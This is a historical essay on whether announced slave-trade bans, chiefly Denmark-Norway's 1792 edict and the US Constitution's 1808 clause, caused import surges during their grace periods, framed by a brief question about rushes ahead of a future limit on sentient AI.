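# Surges in slave imports before trade bans took effect, and whether a future limit on sentient AI would cause a similar rush

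## Why a ban announced in advance can raise imports

The Atlantic slave trade was the forced shipment of Africans to the Americas, where colonists held them in slavery, mostly on plantations. It lasted from the early sixteenth century to the 1860s. SlaveVoyages (2008), a database historians compiled from the surviving records of some 36,000 voyages, estimates that about 12.5 million people were forced aboard in Africa. The trade was near its height when governments began to outlaw it. *Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan 2010) reports that ships carried about 80,000 captives across the Atlantic each year between 1780 and 1810, a little over half of them under the flags of Britain, the United States or Denmark. By the 1810s, ships under those three flags carried almost none.

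Several governments announced bans on the slave trade in advance, some of them years ahead, and in some of these places imports rose sharply before the deadline. How much of the rise did the deadline cause? If governments announced a future limit on creating sentient AI, developers might similarly hurry to build it before the limit took effect. Sentient AI means AI systems with experiences that feel good or bad to them, and people dispute whether any exist.

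### Trade bans and abolition

A trade ban prohibits bringing in newly enslaved people but does not free those already in slavery. Abolition of slavery, which does free them, came decades later in most of the Americas. Politicians of the time understood the difference. Madison's *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records that Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, who wanted to leave the trade alone, told the men drafting the US Constitution that if they meant to treat the matter as a moral one, they "ought to go farther and free those already in the Country".

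A trade ban came with an exemption for existing holdings, a rule that lets people keep and use what they acquired before the ban took effect. Here the holdings were human beings, and their owners could still sell them. SlaveVoyages' *The Intra-American Slave Trade Database* (2018) includes more than 3,200 voyages that took enslaved people from other US ports to New Orleans between 1820 and 1860, and more than 12,000 that took them to Rio de Janeiro between 1831 and 1860, mostly from elsewhere in Brazil. These internal trades continued until slavery was abolished.

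Some slaveholders wanted a trade ban. Morgan describes planters in the older British islands who needed few new captives and hoped that a smaller supply would raise the price of the people they already held. Slaveholders could also argue that slavery would be stronger without the trade, its least defensible part.

A ban's announcement date is the day buyers and traders could first know it was coming, and its effective date is the day importing becomes illegal. The grace period is the time between the two, when anyone may still import. Denmark-Norway's decree of March 1792 took effect on 1 January 1803, so its grace period lasted more than ten years. The announcement date of the American ban is harder to identify. Thomas Jefferson signed the federal ban on 2 March 1807, ten months before it took effect, and Charleston City Paper's *Get as many slaves as you can* describes the flurry of activity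 that followed. But traders may have expected a ban much earlier, because the Constitution, written two decades before, barred Congress from banning the trade only until 1808.

Fear of a ban can also affect a market before any law exists. *Keeping “the wheel in motion”*, a study of credit and prices in the British slave trade from 1755 to 1807, reports that planters who expected abolition soon drove up prices from 1801, six years before Parliament banned the trade.

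### The buyer's calculation

A planter or merchant who expected a trade ban had to decide whether to buy enslaved people now or wait. Reconstructing that decision means treating a person as an asset, as the buyer did. The calculation describes only the buyer's reasoning, so it leaves out the wrong done to the people bought and includes their deaths only as financial losses to others.

Owners expected to hold a person for years, and the price reflected this. Econlib, summarising the work of economic historians on the American South, explains that competition drove prices to the present value of the income buyers expected from a person's forced labour, less the cost of subsistence and management. Distant years counted for less than near ones. Buyers had to estimate both output and costs, as MeasuringWorth points out, since both lay in the future. A trade ban changed these estimates because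 it cut off a supply of new labour without reducing demand, so people already in the country would cost more. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina made this point in 1787, when he complained that Virginia would gain from a ban: "Her slaves will rise in value, & she has more than she wants."

Let P be the price now and H the higher price after an enforced ban. The buyer puts the chance of enforcement at q, and expects the price to stay at P if the government fails to enforce. Let d be the yearly death rate among the people held, r the yearly interest rate, and t the number of years to wait. Buying early in order to resell then pays if

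[qH + (1 − q)P] × [(1 − d)/(1 + r)]^t > P

The first bracket is the price the buyer expects on average. The second reduces that price for each year of waiting by the share of captives who die and the interest the money could have earned elsewhere.

Suppose, using invented figures, that P is 300, H is 450, and d and r are both 10 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of enforcement and one year to wait, the left side comes to about 344, and early purchase pays. With two years to wait, it falls to about 281, and the buyer loses money. A buyer who sees only a 30 per cent chance of enforcement loses money even with one year to wait, because the left side is then about 282. On these numbers, a speculator must put the chance of enforcement above 44 per cent one year out and at nearly 99 per cent two years out. Three years out, the buyer loses money even if enforcement is certain. Speculation of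 this kind therefore pays only near the end of a grace period, which is when some Charleston merchants held captives back for higher prices.

Most buyers, however, wanted labour, and a person forced to work brought in money during the wait. Suppose each person who survives the year brings in 67 after upkeep. On the invented figures, this just covers interest and deaths while the price stays at 300, so in ordinary times the buyer breaks even. The table compares the two kinds of purchase, both at today's price of 300.

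| Chance of enforcement | Years to wait | Value today, resale only | Value today, with earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 344 | 398 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 281 | 380 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 282 | 337 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 56 | 316 |

When enslaved people's labour covers the cost of holding them until the ban, any expected rise in price favours buying early. Ten years before the ban, the gain is small, about 16 on a price of 300, but it grows as the deadline approaches. A surge can therefore begin long before the ban takes effect. Subsidised credit also encourages early buying by lowering the interest rate, r. Denmark-Norway's government lent its planters money to buy people during the grace period.

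Children inherited their enslaved mothers' status, so births offset owners' losses from deaths. Ellsworth observed that in Virginia and Maryland it was cheaper to raise slaves than to import them, while the "sickly rice swamps" further south depended on new arrivals. The work there included weeding in ankle-deep or knee-deep mud. Mancall, Rosenbloom and Weiss (2000), in *South Carolina Slave Prices, 1722-1809*, report that planters in the colony bought more than 32,000 people between 1720 and 1740, yet the enslaved population grew by only 18,000. In the Caribbean, an observer of 1788 quoted by Sheridan (1983) found the enslaved "over-worked and under-fed, even on the mildest and best regulated properties". Such death rates reduced the gain from buying early, but they also meant that a plantation cut off from Africa would lose workers year by year, which gave planters a strong reason to buy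 while it was still legal.

The formula also holds P and H fixed, but both would change in a real market. If many planters rush to buy, sellers raise today's price, and the more people planters bring in, the less scarce labour will be after the deadline. Mancall and colleagues found that the supply of captives to South Carolina responded little to price in the short run and a great deal in the long run. Merchants had to fit out ships and load trade goods, and a voyage took many months. Orders sent from Britain were at least four months out of date by the time a captain received them. A ban announced at short notice should therefore mainly raise prices, while a long grace period leaves time for arrivals to rise too.

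### How historians count

No government kept a single register of the trade, so historians work from customs returns, port records, merchants' letters and shipping news in newspapers, and they usually count by the voyage. Many of these records name a ship but don't say how many people it carried. According to *Volume and Direction of the Atlantic Slave Trade, 1650-1870* (2015), about 25 per cent of known voyages have original figures for the number of people who left Africa, and about 50 per cent have them for the number who arrived in the Americas.

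When SlaveVoyages has a figure for how many people left Africa on a voyage but not for how many landed, it subtracts deaths at the average rate for the African region concerned. When only the number who landed survives, it adds estimated deaths to that number. For nearly 12,800 voyages with neither figure, it uses an average for ships of similar rig and period or, failing that, for a similar place of trade. This is reasonable for a total over centuries but riskier for the last months before a ban, because if captains packed more people aboard as the deadline approached, an average taken over 25 years would hide the increase. The day or month of landing survives for only about half of the voyages, so monthly totals may be unreliable even where yearly totals are sound.

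The numbers of people embarked, landed and re-exported are easy to confuse. Over the whole trade, about 12.5 million people were embarked, meaning forced aboard ships in Africa. About 10.7 million were landed, and most of the other 1.8 million died at sea. On the 6,430 voyages for which a death rate could be calculated, it averaged 12.1 per cent of those embarked, ranging from about 9 per cent on ships from West-central Africa to nearly 20 per cent on ships from South-east Africa. Re-exported captives were people whom traders landed in one colony and then shipped to another. In the 1770s, for example, Cuban buyers bought 3,000 captives in Kingston, Jamaica. These people are part of both Jamaica's landings and Cuba's imports, so adding the two figures counts them twice.

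To measure how a deadline affected a colony's buyers, the useful figure is the number of captives landed, minus those re-exported, plus those brought in from other colonies. This figure is often the hardest to obtain. Many Cuban port records from 1790 to 1820 left out where a ship had come from, and historians at first assumed that any vessel with 100 or more captives had crossed the Atlantic. They later found the missing ports of origin in Havana's newspapers and learned that this assumption was unreliable. Smuggling left even fewer traces. Foreign smugglers may have brought half of the Africans who reached Martinique and Guadeloupe, but no systematic record of this traffic survives.

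### The baseline

An anticipatory surge is a rise in imports during the grace period that would not have happened without the announced ban. Even a good count of arrivals is not enough to identify one. Historians also need a baseline, which is an estimate of what imports would have been without the announcement. They must base this estimate on the years before the announcement, on a similar colony that faced no deadline, or on the conditions that usually affected the trade.

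A rise in one colony's slave imports can be misleading on its own. Jamaica's imports had tripled by 1775, though no ban was approaching. *Keeping “the wheel in motion”* traces the rise to a credit crisis that began in Britain in 1772. Planters in the Windward Islands, who had borrowed heavily to open new estates, could no longer pay on terms that captains would accept, so ships sailed on downwind to Jamaica, where harvests had been good. Within a year Jamaica's trade had almost doubled, while shipments to the Windward Islands had halved and those to Barbados and Virginia had nearly stopped. Much of Jamaica's increase was therefore trade diverted from other colonies.

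War, like credit, is a rival cause to check. American privateers captured a tenth of the British slave ships arriving in the West Indies in 1776 and a quarter the next year, and by 1780 the British trade had fallen to its lowest level of the century. It recovered quickly after the peace of 1783, so a data series starting in 1780 would show a steep rise unrelated to any deadline. Crop prices mattered at least as much. Mancall and colleagues found that the price of rice was the main influence on the demand for slaves in South Carolina. New land also increased demand. George Mason of Virginia warned the Constitutional Convention in 1787 that western settlers were "already calling out for slaves for their new lands".

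Lifting an earlier restriction can raise imports, and this is the cause most easily confused with a coming ban. When a colony reopens its ports after a closure, buyers make up for years of postponed purchases. People whom smugglers would have landed secretly now pass through customs, so recorded imports rise by more than actual imports do. If the reopened trade also has a known end date, buyers are making up for the closure and buying ahead of the ban at the same time.

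Prices can partly show why imports rose. When ships come because other markets have weakened, imports tend to rise while prices fall. In 1793 a new credit crisis diverted ships to Jamaica, where landings rose by half in a year, and a Liverpool firm complained of slow sales and low average prices in the West Indies. When planters want more enslaved people, imports and prices rise together, but prices can't show whether planters fear a ban or are selling more sugar. Both applied in the British Caribbean in the early 1790s. The abolition campaign in Parliament had made planters fear for their supply, and British sugar gained a larger market after the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, France's richest sugar colony, revolted in 1791. In response to this demand, British traders landed 42,192 captives in the Caribbean in 1793, the most in any year up to then. Many of the ships had set out before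 the credit crisis reduced demand. The revolt cannot account for all of the demand, since a Kingston merchant was already calling it "brisk & firm" in June 1790. But the merchant also mentioned that planters were getting out of debt, so fear of a ban may not explain the rest.

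## Denmark-Norway's ban of 1792 and its ten-year grace period

In 1792 Denmark and Norway were one kingdom. It owned three Caribbean islands with a combined area of 333 square kilometres: St. Thomas, St. John and St. Croix, which had the best sugar land. The kingdom also held forts on the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, where its traders bought captives. Danish ships carried only about 1 per cent of the Africans taken across the Atlantic, but Denmark-Norway was the first slave-trading state to decide on a ban. Its government wanted imports to rise before the ban took effect.

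### How the ban was made

Danes argued little about the slave trade before the 1790s, and those who wanted to end it rarely proposed ending slavery too. In *Danmarks slavehandelsforbud 1792*, the archivist Erik Gøbel (2009) recounts that the bishop of Copenhagen defended the trade in 1760, arguing that Africans were so poor at home that slavery made them no worse off, and that they could become Christians in the West Indies. The main Danish attack on the trade came from a doctor, Paul Erdmann Isert. In October 1786 he left the Gold Coast for St. Croix on the *Christiansborg* with 452 captives, who rose against the crew and took over much of the ship. Thirty-four captives died before the crew regained control, and Isert was badly wounded. In 1788 he published a book on the horrors of the trade, and he wanted to grow sugar in Africa instead.

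Ernst Schimmelmann brought the question into government. He was finance minister and one of three men who had effectively ruled the kingdom since a coup in 1784. He also ran his family's firm, which held more than a thousand people in slavery on four plantations. The plantations produced 350 tons of sugar and 175,000 litres of rum a year and supplied most of his income. The firm also owned a sugar refinery in Copenhagen, just over a dozen ships and a factory that made guns, one of the goods that Danish traders exchanged for captives.

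In April 1791 the British House of Commons voted down a proposal to end the slave trade. Schimmelmann expected Parliament to ban the trade soon and then press other countries to do the same. He sounded out his colleagues in private that summer, and on 16 July he dictated a twenty-page memorandum for a commission that the king did not appoint until 5 August. The commission's official purpose was to improve how the slave trade was run. Schimmelmann was its chairman, according to the Danish National Archives' *Timeline on the Danish slave trade*. He sat with six senior officials, and his private secretary served as the commission's secretary.

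The commissioners' report, signed on 28 December 1791, largely followed Schimmelmann's memorandum. They argued that the slave trade mattered very little to Danish commerce and shipping. But the plantations still depended on new arrivals, because more enslaved people died there each year than were born. The commissioners therefore proposed ten years of free imports, to enlarge the enslaved population and correct its balance of ages and sexes. Owners would receive financial help, and the government would persuade them that better treatment was profitable. Once births kept up with deaths, the islands could do without the trade. The commissioners added that a Danish ban would make a strong impression on other slave-trading nations.

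Christian VII signed the edict on 16 March 1792, and the ban was to take effect on 1 January 1803. A few insiders had known of the plan since the previous July, but the public learned of it only in March, and the news then had to cross the Atlantic.

### Terms that encouraged buying

The edict required Danish subjects to stop all slave trading outside the Danish West Indies from its effective date, but owners could go on buying and selling people within the islands. Before that date, ships of any nation could bring captives to the islands, and the importer could export a certain amount of sugar for each person landed. This was presumably meant to attract foreign captains, who needed a return cargo, since the islands' raw sugar normally went to Denmark for refining. The edict also forbade anyone to export enslaved people from the colony, which kept the new arrivals on Danish plantations.

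The sugar allowance was meant above all to bring in women. In the 1780s, 56 per cent of the captives on Danish ships were men and 10 per cent were boys, so only about a third were women and girls. A population with so few women could not easily replace itself. The National Museum of Denmark's *The Danish Colony in the West Indies* adds that the government gave tax relief for bringing in women, and that there was talk of plantations where enslaved women would raise the next generation of slaves.

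State loans further reduced the cost of buying enslaved people. A commission of 30 August 1793 gave financial assistance to planters on St. Croix, and its *Files concerning valuations of the need for Negroes*, held by the Danish National Archives, run until 1803. The archives also hold the commission's *Incoming applications concerning the Negro loan of June 11, 1800*, so the state was still offering planters money for this purpose two and a half years before the deadline.

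Many of the borrowers already owed the state money. The Danish National Archives' *Sources on slavery in the Danish West Indies* explains that the state took over large loans in 1786 that planters had raised in the Netherlands. It then required the indebted plantations to report regularly, including lists of who was ill, whom the managers had punished and why. A plantation that ran short of workers might never repay its debts, so the government had a financial reason to want the estates fully staffed before the trade closed.

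The preamble to the edict explains the purpose, stating that the islands could do without further purchases "after the plantations have been stocked with a sufficient number". It also promises to aid planters who needed it and to encourage marriage and moral instruction among the enslaved.

### Why the government acted

Historians disagree about why the government wanted to end the trade. Gøbel gives Schimmelmann several motives: a humanitarian conviction, the expected British ban, and the poor profits of a Danish trade that had to pay for its African forts. The edict contains no moral argument against the trade, but this tells us little about Schimmelmann's own views, because he needed the support of other officials and may have left his moral reasons out. He was proposing to cut off the labour supply of plantations that provided most of his income, though ten years of subsidised imports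 would protect those plantations, and he never proposed freeing the people he held there.

Deaths at sea cost the traders money, which the National Museum of Denmark considers the ultimate reason for the ban. But people had been dying on Danish slave ships for more than a century, so this does not explain why the government acted in 1792, or why it then allowed ten years of heavier trading.

The expected British ban explains the timing better, and also the long delay. If Britain ended its own trade and then forced other countries to follow, the Danish islands would lose their supply of captives on a date Copenhagen had not chosen. The government could prepare for this by setting a date itself and filling the plantations first. Pernille Røge's 2014 article, *Why the Danes got there first*, also looks beyond Denmark, and its subtitle calls it a "trans-imperial study" of the decision.

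Einarsson (2026), in *Imperial Reform and the 1792 Abolition of the Danish Slave Trade*, accepts that humanitarian feeling and fear of a British ban may have contributed to the edict, but treats it as one of the government's economic reforms. In the years before 1792, the government had ended long-standing trade monopolies in Iceland and in Finnmark, the far north of Norway, and had debated ending the one in Greenland. It was also reforming agriculture at home. Einarsson sees these reforms as signs of a new belief in free trade and free labour. The belief in free trade helps explain why the government opened the slave trade, which had been under monopoly control, to all Danish nationals during the grace period. A belief in free labour is harder to reconcile with the government's paying for more people to be enslaved on its islands.

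Like ministers, planters in the Danish islands could follow the news from London, and some might have bought slaves early for fear of a British ban even if Denmark-Norway had not passed its own. A fair estimate of imports without the edict would include those purchases.

### The rise in imports

Gøbel reports that from 1793 to 1802, an average of 13 Danish ships a year carried 2,500 captives across the Atlantic, far more than in any earlier period. The whole Danish trade, from the 1660s to 1802, carried about 100,000 people on about 350 voyages. The last ten years of this roughly 140-year trade therefore accounted for about a quarter of the people and more than a third of the voyages.

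The early decades make a poor baseline because the trade was so small. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, gives an average of only 236 people a year for 1660 to 1733. The 1780s are a better guide. *Om forholdene på danske slaveskibe*, Green-Pedersen's study of conditions on Danish slave ships, lists 35 voyages between 1777 and 1789. Gøbel found that Danish slave ships of the 1780s carried 349 captives on average. Multiplying the two gives about 12,200 people in thirteen years, or 940 a year. The true figure must be somewhat higher, because Green-Pedersen left out voyages for which the deaths of either captives or sailors were unknown.

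A second estimate is similar. EHNE puts the total for 1660 to 1806 at 100,000 to 110,000 people. Subtracting its figures for the years up to 1733 and from 1793 onwards leaves an average of about 790 to 960 people a year for 1734 to 1792.

| Period | Captives a year on Danish ships | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1660–1733 | 236 | EHNE's average |
| 1734–1792 | 790 to 960 | what remains of EHNE's total |
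| 1777–1789 | at least 940 | 35 voyages at 349 people each |
| 1793–1802 | 2,500 | Gøbel's average |

On these figures, the trade grew to about two and a half times its earlier level. Even if Green-Pedersen's list leaves out a quarter of the voyages, which would raise the baseline to about 1,250 a year, the trade still doubled.

The number of ships is harder to explain. Thirteen slave ships a year would make 130 voyages in the grace period alone, but Gøbel's earlier study, *Den danske besejling af Vestindien og Guinea 1671-1838*, counted only 48 voyages from Denmark to the Caribbean by way of Africa between 1783 and 1807, fewer a year than between 1755 and 1782. The count comes from the registers of Algerian sea passes, which protected Danish ships from North African corsairs and had to be carried by every captain bound for distant waters.

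Most of those ships must therefore have started somewhere else, probably in the Caribbean. Gøbel mentions that some vessels sailed back and forth between the West Indies and Africa, though nobody knows how many. The loads also fit a Caribbean origin, since an average of 2,500 people on 13 ships is about 190 a ship, little more than half the load of the 1780s, which suggests smaller vessels. If such vessels were already sailing in the 1780s but are missing from the earlier lists, the baseline is too low and the rise was smaller than it looks.

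Other counts of the whole Danish trade range from about 260 voyages (EHNE) to 430 (Aarhus University). Estimates of the number of people transported vary less. Most are 100,000 or a little more, although the National Museum of Denmark estimates 120,000. These differences cast little doubt on the rise itself, but its exact size is uncertain.

The long grace period gave traders time to respond. The eight Danish slaving voyages for which Green-Pedersen found dates lasted about two years on average from departure to return. Ships spent much of that time on the African coast waiting for captives. The *Christiansborg*, on the voyage that Isert joined, left Copenhagen in the autumn of 1785 and reached Accra in eight weeks, but did not sail for St. Croix until October 1786, arriving that December. A merchant in Copenhagen who sent out a ship on hearing of the edict could expect to land captives in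 1793 and still have time for several more voyages before the deadline.

### Where the captives went, and how many died

The enslaved population of the Danish islands rose from 28,000 in 1791 to 36,000 in 1803, while Danish ships took about 25,000 people from Africa. Deaths at sea, sales to foreign islands, and deaths on the plantations explain why the population grew by only 8,000.

The commission of 1791 calculated that 16 per cent of captives on Danish ships in the 1780s usually died on the crossing, which took about three months. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 25,000 died at sea. Green-Pedersen's average for 35 voyages is similar, at 15 per cent. But on 29 of those voyages an average of 10 per cent died, and on the other six the average was 40 per cent. On most of the ships with the highest death rates, many sailors died too, possibly of the same diseases.

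EHNE estimates that only 60 per cent of the captives on Danish ships in the eighteenth century were bound for the Danish islands, and that the rest ended up in neighbouring colonies. In the 1780s most of the foreign buyers were French. The Danish islands' share may have changed after 1792, because the edict banned exports from the colony and the loans helped Danish planters to buy. The table therefore covers two cases, one in which all the survivors stayed in the Danish islands and one in which 60 per cent did.

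| | All survivors stay | 60 per cent stay |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from Africa on Danish ships, 1793–1802 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Died at sea, at 16 per cent | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Went to foreign islands | 0 | 8,400 |
| Landed and stayed in the Danish islands | 21,000 | 12,600 |
| Growth of the enslaved population, 1791–1803 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths in the islands beyond the number of births | 13,000 | 4,600 |

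The last row counts everyone missing from the population count as a death, although a few will have escaped or gained their freedom. It also leaves out the people whom foreign ships landed under the edict's open-door rule, and each of them who stayed would add one to the excess of deaths. Even so, the figures are compatible. With an average enslaved population of about 32,000, deaths would have exceeded births by between 1 and 3.5 per cent of the population each year.

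According to the National Museum of Denmark's *Slavery and Slave Trade*, sellers auctioned arriving captives, and families often ended up on different plantations. Families that stayed together lived in fear that an owner would later sell one of them. The work was so hard that deaths outnumbered births.

The commissioners had hoped that the coming ban would change this, because planters who could no longer replace the dead would have to keep people alive and help them raise children. Justin Roberts, Philip Morgan and Rasmus Christensen tested this idea in their essay *The Paradox of Abolition*, which covers St. Croix from 1792 to 1804. According to *New Publication* (2024), a notice from In the Same Sea, the Copenhagen research project where Christensen worked, mortality among the enslaved rose in both the short and the long term.

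The essay attributes the higher mortality to planters, who imported captives in very large numbers and then worked everyone harder. Many also planted part of their land with Otaheite cane, which needed more labour but grew on poorer soil, so they could extend their fields. Planters used the larger workforce to make more sugar rather than to reduce each person's work.

High sugar profits could have caused some of this without a ban. The US National Park Service's *Saint Croix's Golden Age of Sugar* notes that the island's good years coincided with wars between the colonial powers, and that production was high and prices were stable in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Planters had reason to expand in such years, but they needed more workers to do so, and the edict and the loans made enslaved workers easier to buy.

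Population figures for St. Croix alone are hard to compare. EHNE puts the island's enslaved population at about 25,000 in the 1780s, and the National Park Service gives 26,500 for 1803. It is hard to believe that St. Croix, where most of the sugar grew, gained only 1,500 people while St. Thomas and St. John gained most of the other 6,500, so the two counts probably covered different groups of people.

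The rise in imports also increased deaths on Danish ships. If the trade had stayed at 940 people a year, these ships would have carried about 15,600 fewer people during the grace period, and at the usual death rate about 2,500 fewer would have died on board. The edict did not necessarily cause all of these deaths, because traders of other nations might have carried some of those people instead.

### The planters' bet

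The state's plan depended on planters believing that the ban would be enforced. According to Gøbel, they bet that it would not be. That helps explain why they bought new people and did so little to improve conditions for those they already held. Better food, lighter work and time to care for infants would have cost money at once and produced new workers only after many years. The expense made sense for an owner who expected the supply from Africa to stop, but one who expected it to continue could buy adults with a state loan instead. The loans therefore weakened the incentive that the ban was supposed to create.

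The planters sent several appeals to Copenhagen to postpone the ban. The government refused, and the ban took effect on 1 January 1803. Many owners still insisted that they could not maintain their workforce without imports, so in 1804 officials surveyed every plantation on the three islands to find out whether the transition should be extended. They recorded each enslaved person's sex, age, marital status, birthplace, occupation and religion, and counted the houses and the land set aside for growing food. After the survey, the government again refused to extend the deadline, according to the Danish National Archives.

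The refusal is striking because the plan had not worked. The enslaved population was meant to be able to reproduce itself by 1803, but deaths still exceeded births. A government that cared only about the labour supply would have had good reason to give the planters more time. The refusal suggests that ministers either wanted the trade to end for other reasons or thought another extension would only lead to more appeals.

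Enforcement was much weaker outside the plantations. A few Danish ships went on trading illegally, and some Danish sailors joined foreign slavers, including Spanish ones. Nobody knows the extent of this traffic. EHNE's average of 2,577 people a year on Danish ships covers 1793 to 1806, and the last four of those years came after the ban took effect. If both this average and Gøbel's are right, Danish ships carried about 11,000 people in those four years, which is more per year than before the ban took effect. It seems more likely that one of the averages is wrong, or that EHNE's includes ships that Gøbel did not count.

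Foreign traders could also legally use St. Thomas, a free port where ships from Africa called on their way to other nations' colonies. Although the ban had stopped Danish planters from buying newly arrived Africans, Danish officials counted about 2,000 captives a year passing through the port between 1803 and 1807, almost as many as had survived the crossing on Danish ships in each year of the grace period. British forces occupied the islands in December 1807 and ended this traffic. On the Gold Coast, where slave trading was almost the only reason for the Danish presence, the slave trade continued nearly unhindered into the 1820s with the help of local Danish officials. Slavery in the Danish West Indies lasted until 1848.

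### How much of the rise the deadline caused

If most planters doubted that the government would enforce the ban, fear of a shortage can explain only part of their buying. Cheap loans and open ports encouraged purchases whether or not planters believed in the deadline. But EHNE attributes the rise in demand to planters who hoped to build a workforce that could reproduce itself, which implies that some took the ban seriously. The repeated appeals suggest the same, since people have little reason to petition against a law they are sure will be ignored. Planters probably thought the ban uncertain and bought partly in case it took effect.

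The purchases encouraged by the loans and open ports were still part of the anticipatory surge, because the commissioners proposed financial help and free imports to prepare for the end of the trade. The government was the one acting in anticipation, by helping planters buy more slaves. Einarsson's account complicates this, because a government that was already dismantling monopolies might have opened the slave trade to all its subjects anyway. But it is much harder to see why it would have lent planters money to increase their purchases rapidly if it had expected the supply to continue.

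War is the main rival explanation for the growth after 1792. Britain and France were at war from 1793, and Denmark-Norway stayed neutral for nearly all of the grace period. Gøbel describes an almost unlimited demand for neutral Danish ships and goods between 1792 and 1807, interrupted in 1801 by a short war with Britain. EHNE notes that earlier periods of Danish neutrality had also been good for the slave trade. Some of the growth would therefore have come without the edict.

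Denmark-Norway was also neutral during the American War of Independence, which allows a rough check on the effect of neutrality. The tonnage of Danish ships sailing to the West Indies nearly tripled between 1780 and 1782. Those years fall within Green-Pedersen's list, so the baseline of 940 captives a year already includes a wartime boom, yet the trade of the 1790s was about two and a half times as large. The comparison is imperfect, because the later wars lasted longer and the revolt in Saint-Domingue had raised demand for sugar from other islands. But neutrality alone had not produced such a large slave trade before.

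Sales to foreigners also limit how much of the rise can be due to Danish planters. If foreign buyers took their usual 40 per cent, about 8,400 of the survivors went to people who faced no Danish deadline and could not have received Danish loans. Planters in the Danish islands would then have bought about 1,260 people a year from Danish ships, compared with about 470 before the edict. That would be about 8,000 extra people over ten years, including any bought because sugar profits were high. But the traders did face a deadline. From 1803 they could no longer legally use their ships and African contacts for this business, so they had reason to fit in as many voyages as they could before then, whoever bought the captives.

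Yearly figures could separate these causes better than a ten-year average. If war was the main cause, landings should have jumped soon after 1793 and fallen in 1802, when Britain and France were briefly at peace. If loans mattered most, landings should have risen after each new offer of credit, such as the one in 1800. Fear of the deadline would have made 1802 one of the busiest years, even though peace had removed the advantage of a neutral flag.

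## The United States Constitution's bar on a federal ban before 1808

The United States Constitution, drafted in the summer of 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Planters who read it could not tell whether Congress would ban the trade then. Denmark-Norway's edict of 1792, by contrast, set the date on which importing enslaved people would become illegal.

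### What the clause did

The clause opens Article I, Section 9, which lists what Congress may not do. It forbade Congress to keep out "such Persons" as the existing states chose to admit before 1808, and it never uses the word "slave". Until then, Congress could tax each person brought in, up to ten dollars per person. Article V, which governs amendments, barred any change to the clause before 1808.

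The protection covered only states that already existed, so Congress could ban imports into the western territories, and it did so for Mississippi in 1798. Each state could also close its own ports at any time. In March 1790, after Quakers and a Pennsylvania abolition society petitioned Congress, the House of Representatives adopted resolutions on its other powers, printed in The Founders' Constitution's *House of Representatives, Slave Trade*. The House concluded that Congress could stop Americans from supplying captives to foreign buyers and could make rules for the humane treatment of captives whom Americans carried to the states that admitted them. Congress outlawed supplying foreign buyers in 1794 and strengthened that law in 1800.

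Lloyd and Martinez point out in *The Slave Trade Clause* that the Constitution did not guarantee that Congress would ever ban slave imports, so the clause did not begin a grace period by the definition used for Denmark-Norway. Buyers could be sure that there would be no federal ban for twenty years, but they had to guess what would happen from 1808 onward.

### The bargain of August 1787

Americans in nine colonies passed nineteen measures banning or limiting slave imports between 1763 and 1776, by Woodward-Burns's (2026) count. By 1787 only the three southernmost states still had a strong interest in importing slaves, and two of them, South Carolina and Georgia, made being allowed to continue a condition of joining the new union.

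The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025) shows that the first draft, which John Rutledge of South Carolina presented on 6 August, forbade Congress ever to ban or tax slave imports. Two days later, Rufus King of Massachusetts objected that he had hoped for at least a time limit. On 21 August, Luther Martin of Maryland proposed letting Congress tax or prohibit the trade.

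Rutledge answered that religion and humanity had nothing to do with the question, which was whether the southern states would be part of the union. Charles Pinckney said that South Carolina could never accept a constitution that prohibited the trade. His cousin, General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, added that the state's voters would reject it even if every South Carolina delegate signed it and campaigned for it. Abraham Baldwin said that Georgia had also decided against a ban.

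Charles Pinckney and Baldwin also thought that their states, if left alone, would probably stop importing slaves. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected that if the two states really meant to give up the trade soon, they would not refuse to join a union that might prohibit it. General Pinckney then admitted that he did not expect South Carolina to stop slave imports for good any time soon, but only to "stop them occasionally as she now does".

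The Convention did not test the southern states' threats to stay out of the union. John Dickinson of Delaware doubted that they would stay out over a power that Congress was unlikely to use at once. Roger Sherman of Connecticut thought Congress would use the power and would have a duty to, but he would rather let the southern states import people than lose those states from the union. The Convention sent the question to a committee with one member from each state present.

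On 24 August the committee proposed that Congress be barred from banning slave imports before 1800 but allowed to tax them in the meantime. It also dropped a rule, favoured by southerners, that would have required a two-thirds majority for laws on shipping. New England's shipowners wanted such laws, which would now need only a simple majority.

The next day General Pinckney moved to change 1800 to 1808, and Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts seconded him. The notes record no reason for the extra eight years. James Madison objected that twenty years would produce "all the mischief that can be apprehended from the liberty to import slaves". He added that so long a term would be more dishonourable to the country's character than saying nothing about the subject. The Center's text has "National character" in this remark, while Teaching American History's *CC Day 70* has "American character".

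The motion passed by seven states to four. New Hampshire, Massachusetts and Connecticut voted for it with Maryland, the Carolinas and Georgia. New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia voted against. The historian W. E. B. Du Bois, in *The Suppression of the African Slave-Trade* (1896), infers a second bargain between New England and the South from how little debate the extension drew. The votes fit this reading, although Madison's notes describe no such deal.

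The delegates then set the maximum tax. King and John Langdon of New Hampshire said the power to tax was given in exchange for the protection of imports, and General Pinckney agreed. Gorham described the tax as a way to discourage the trade. Sherman replied that it was too small for that and could only be meant to raise revenue. On 10 September Rutledge refused to accept an amendment process that would let other states reopen the matter, and the Convention added the restriction in Article V.

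Madison objected to the "mischief" of imports that would happen because Congress lacked the power to stop them. This was different from an anticipatory surge, because planters might have made the same purchases even if nobody had ever mentioned 1808.

### Two readings of 1808

Supporters of the Constitution had to defend the clause to voters who wanted opposite things from it. *James Wilson in the Pennsylvania Convention* records Wilson's northern defence of 3 December 1787. He said that the Articles of Confederation let the states import people for as long as they pleased, while the new Constitution would let Congress stop them after 1808, whatever any state wanted. Wilson saw this as "laying the foundation for banishing slavery out of this country", by the same gradual change that Pennsylvania had chosen. He regretted the delay but hoped that the trade would be prohibited in a few years.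 He also called the ten-dollar tax a partial prohibition, though the tax was small, as Sherman had already pointed out.

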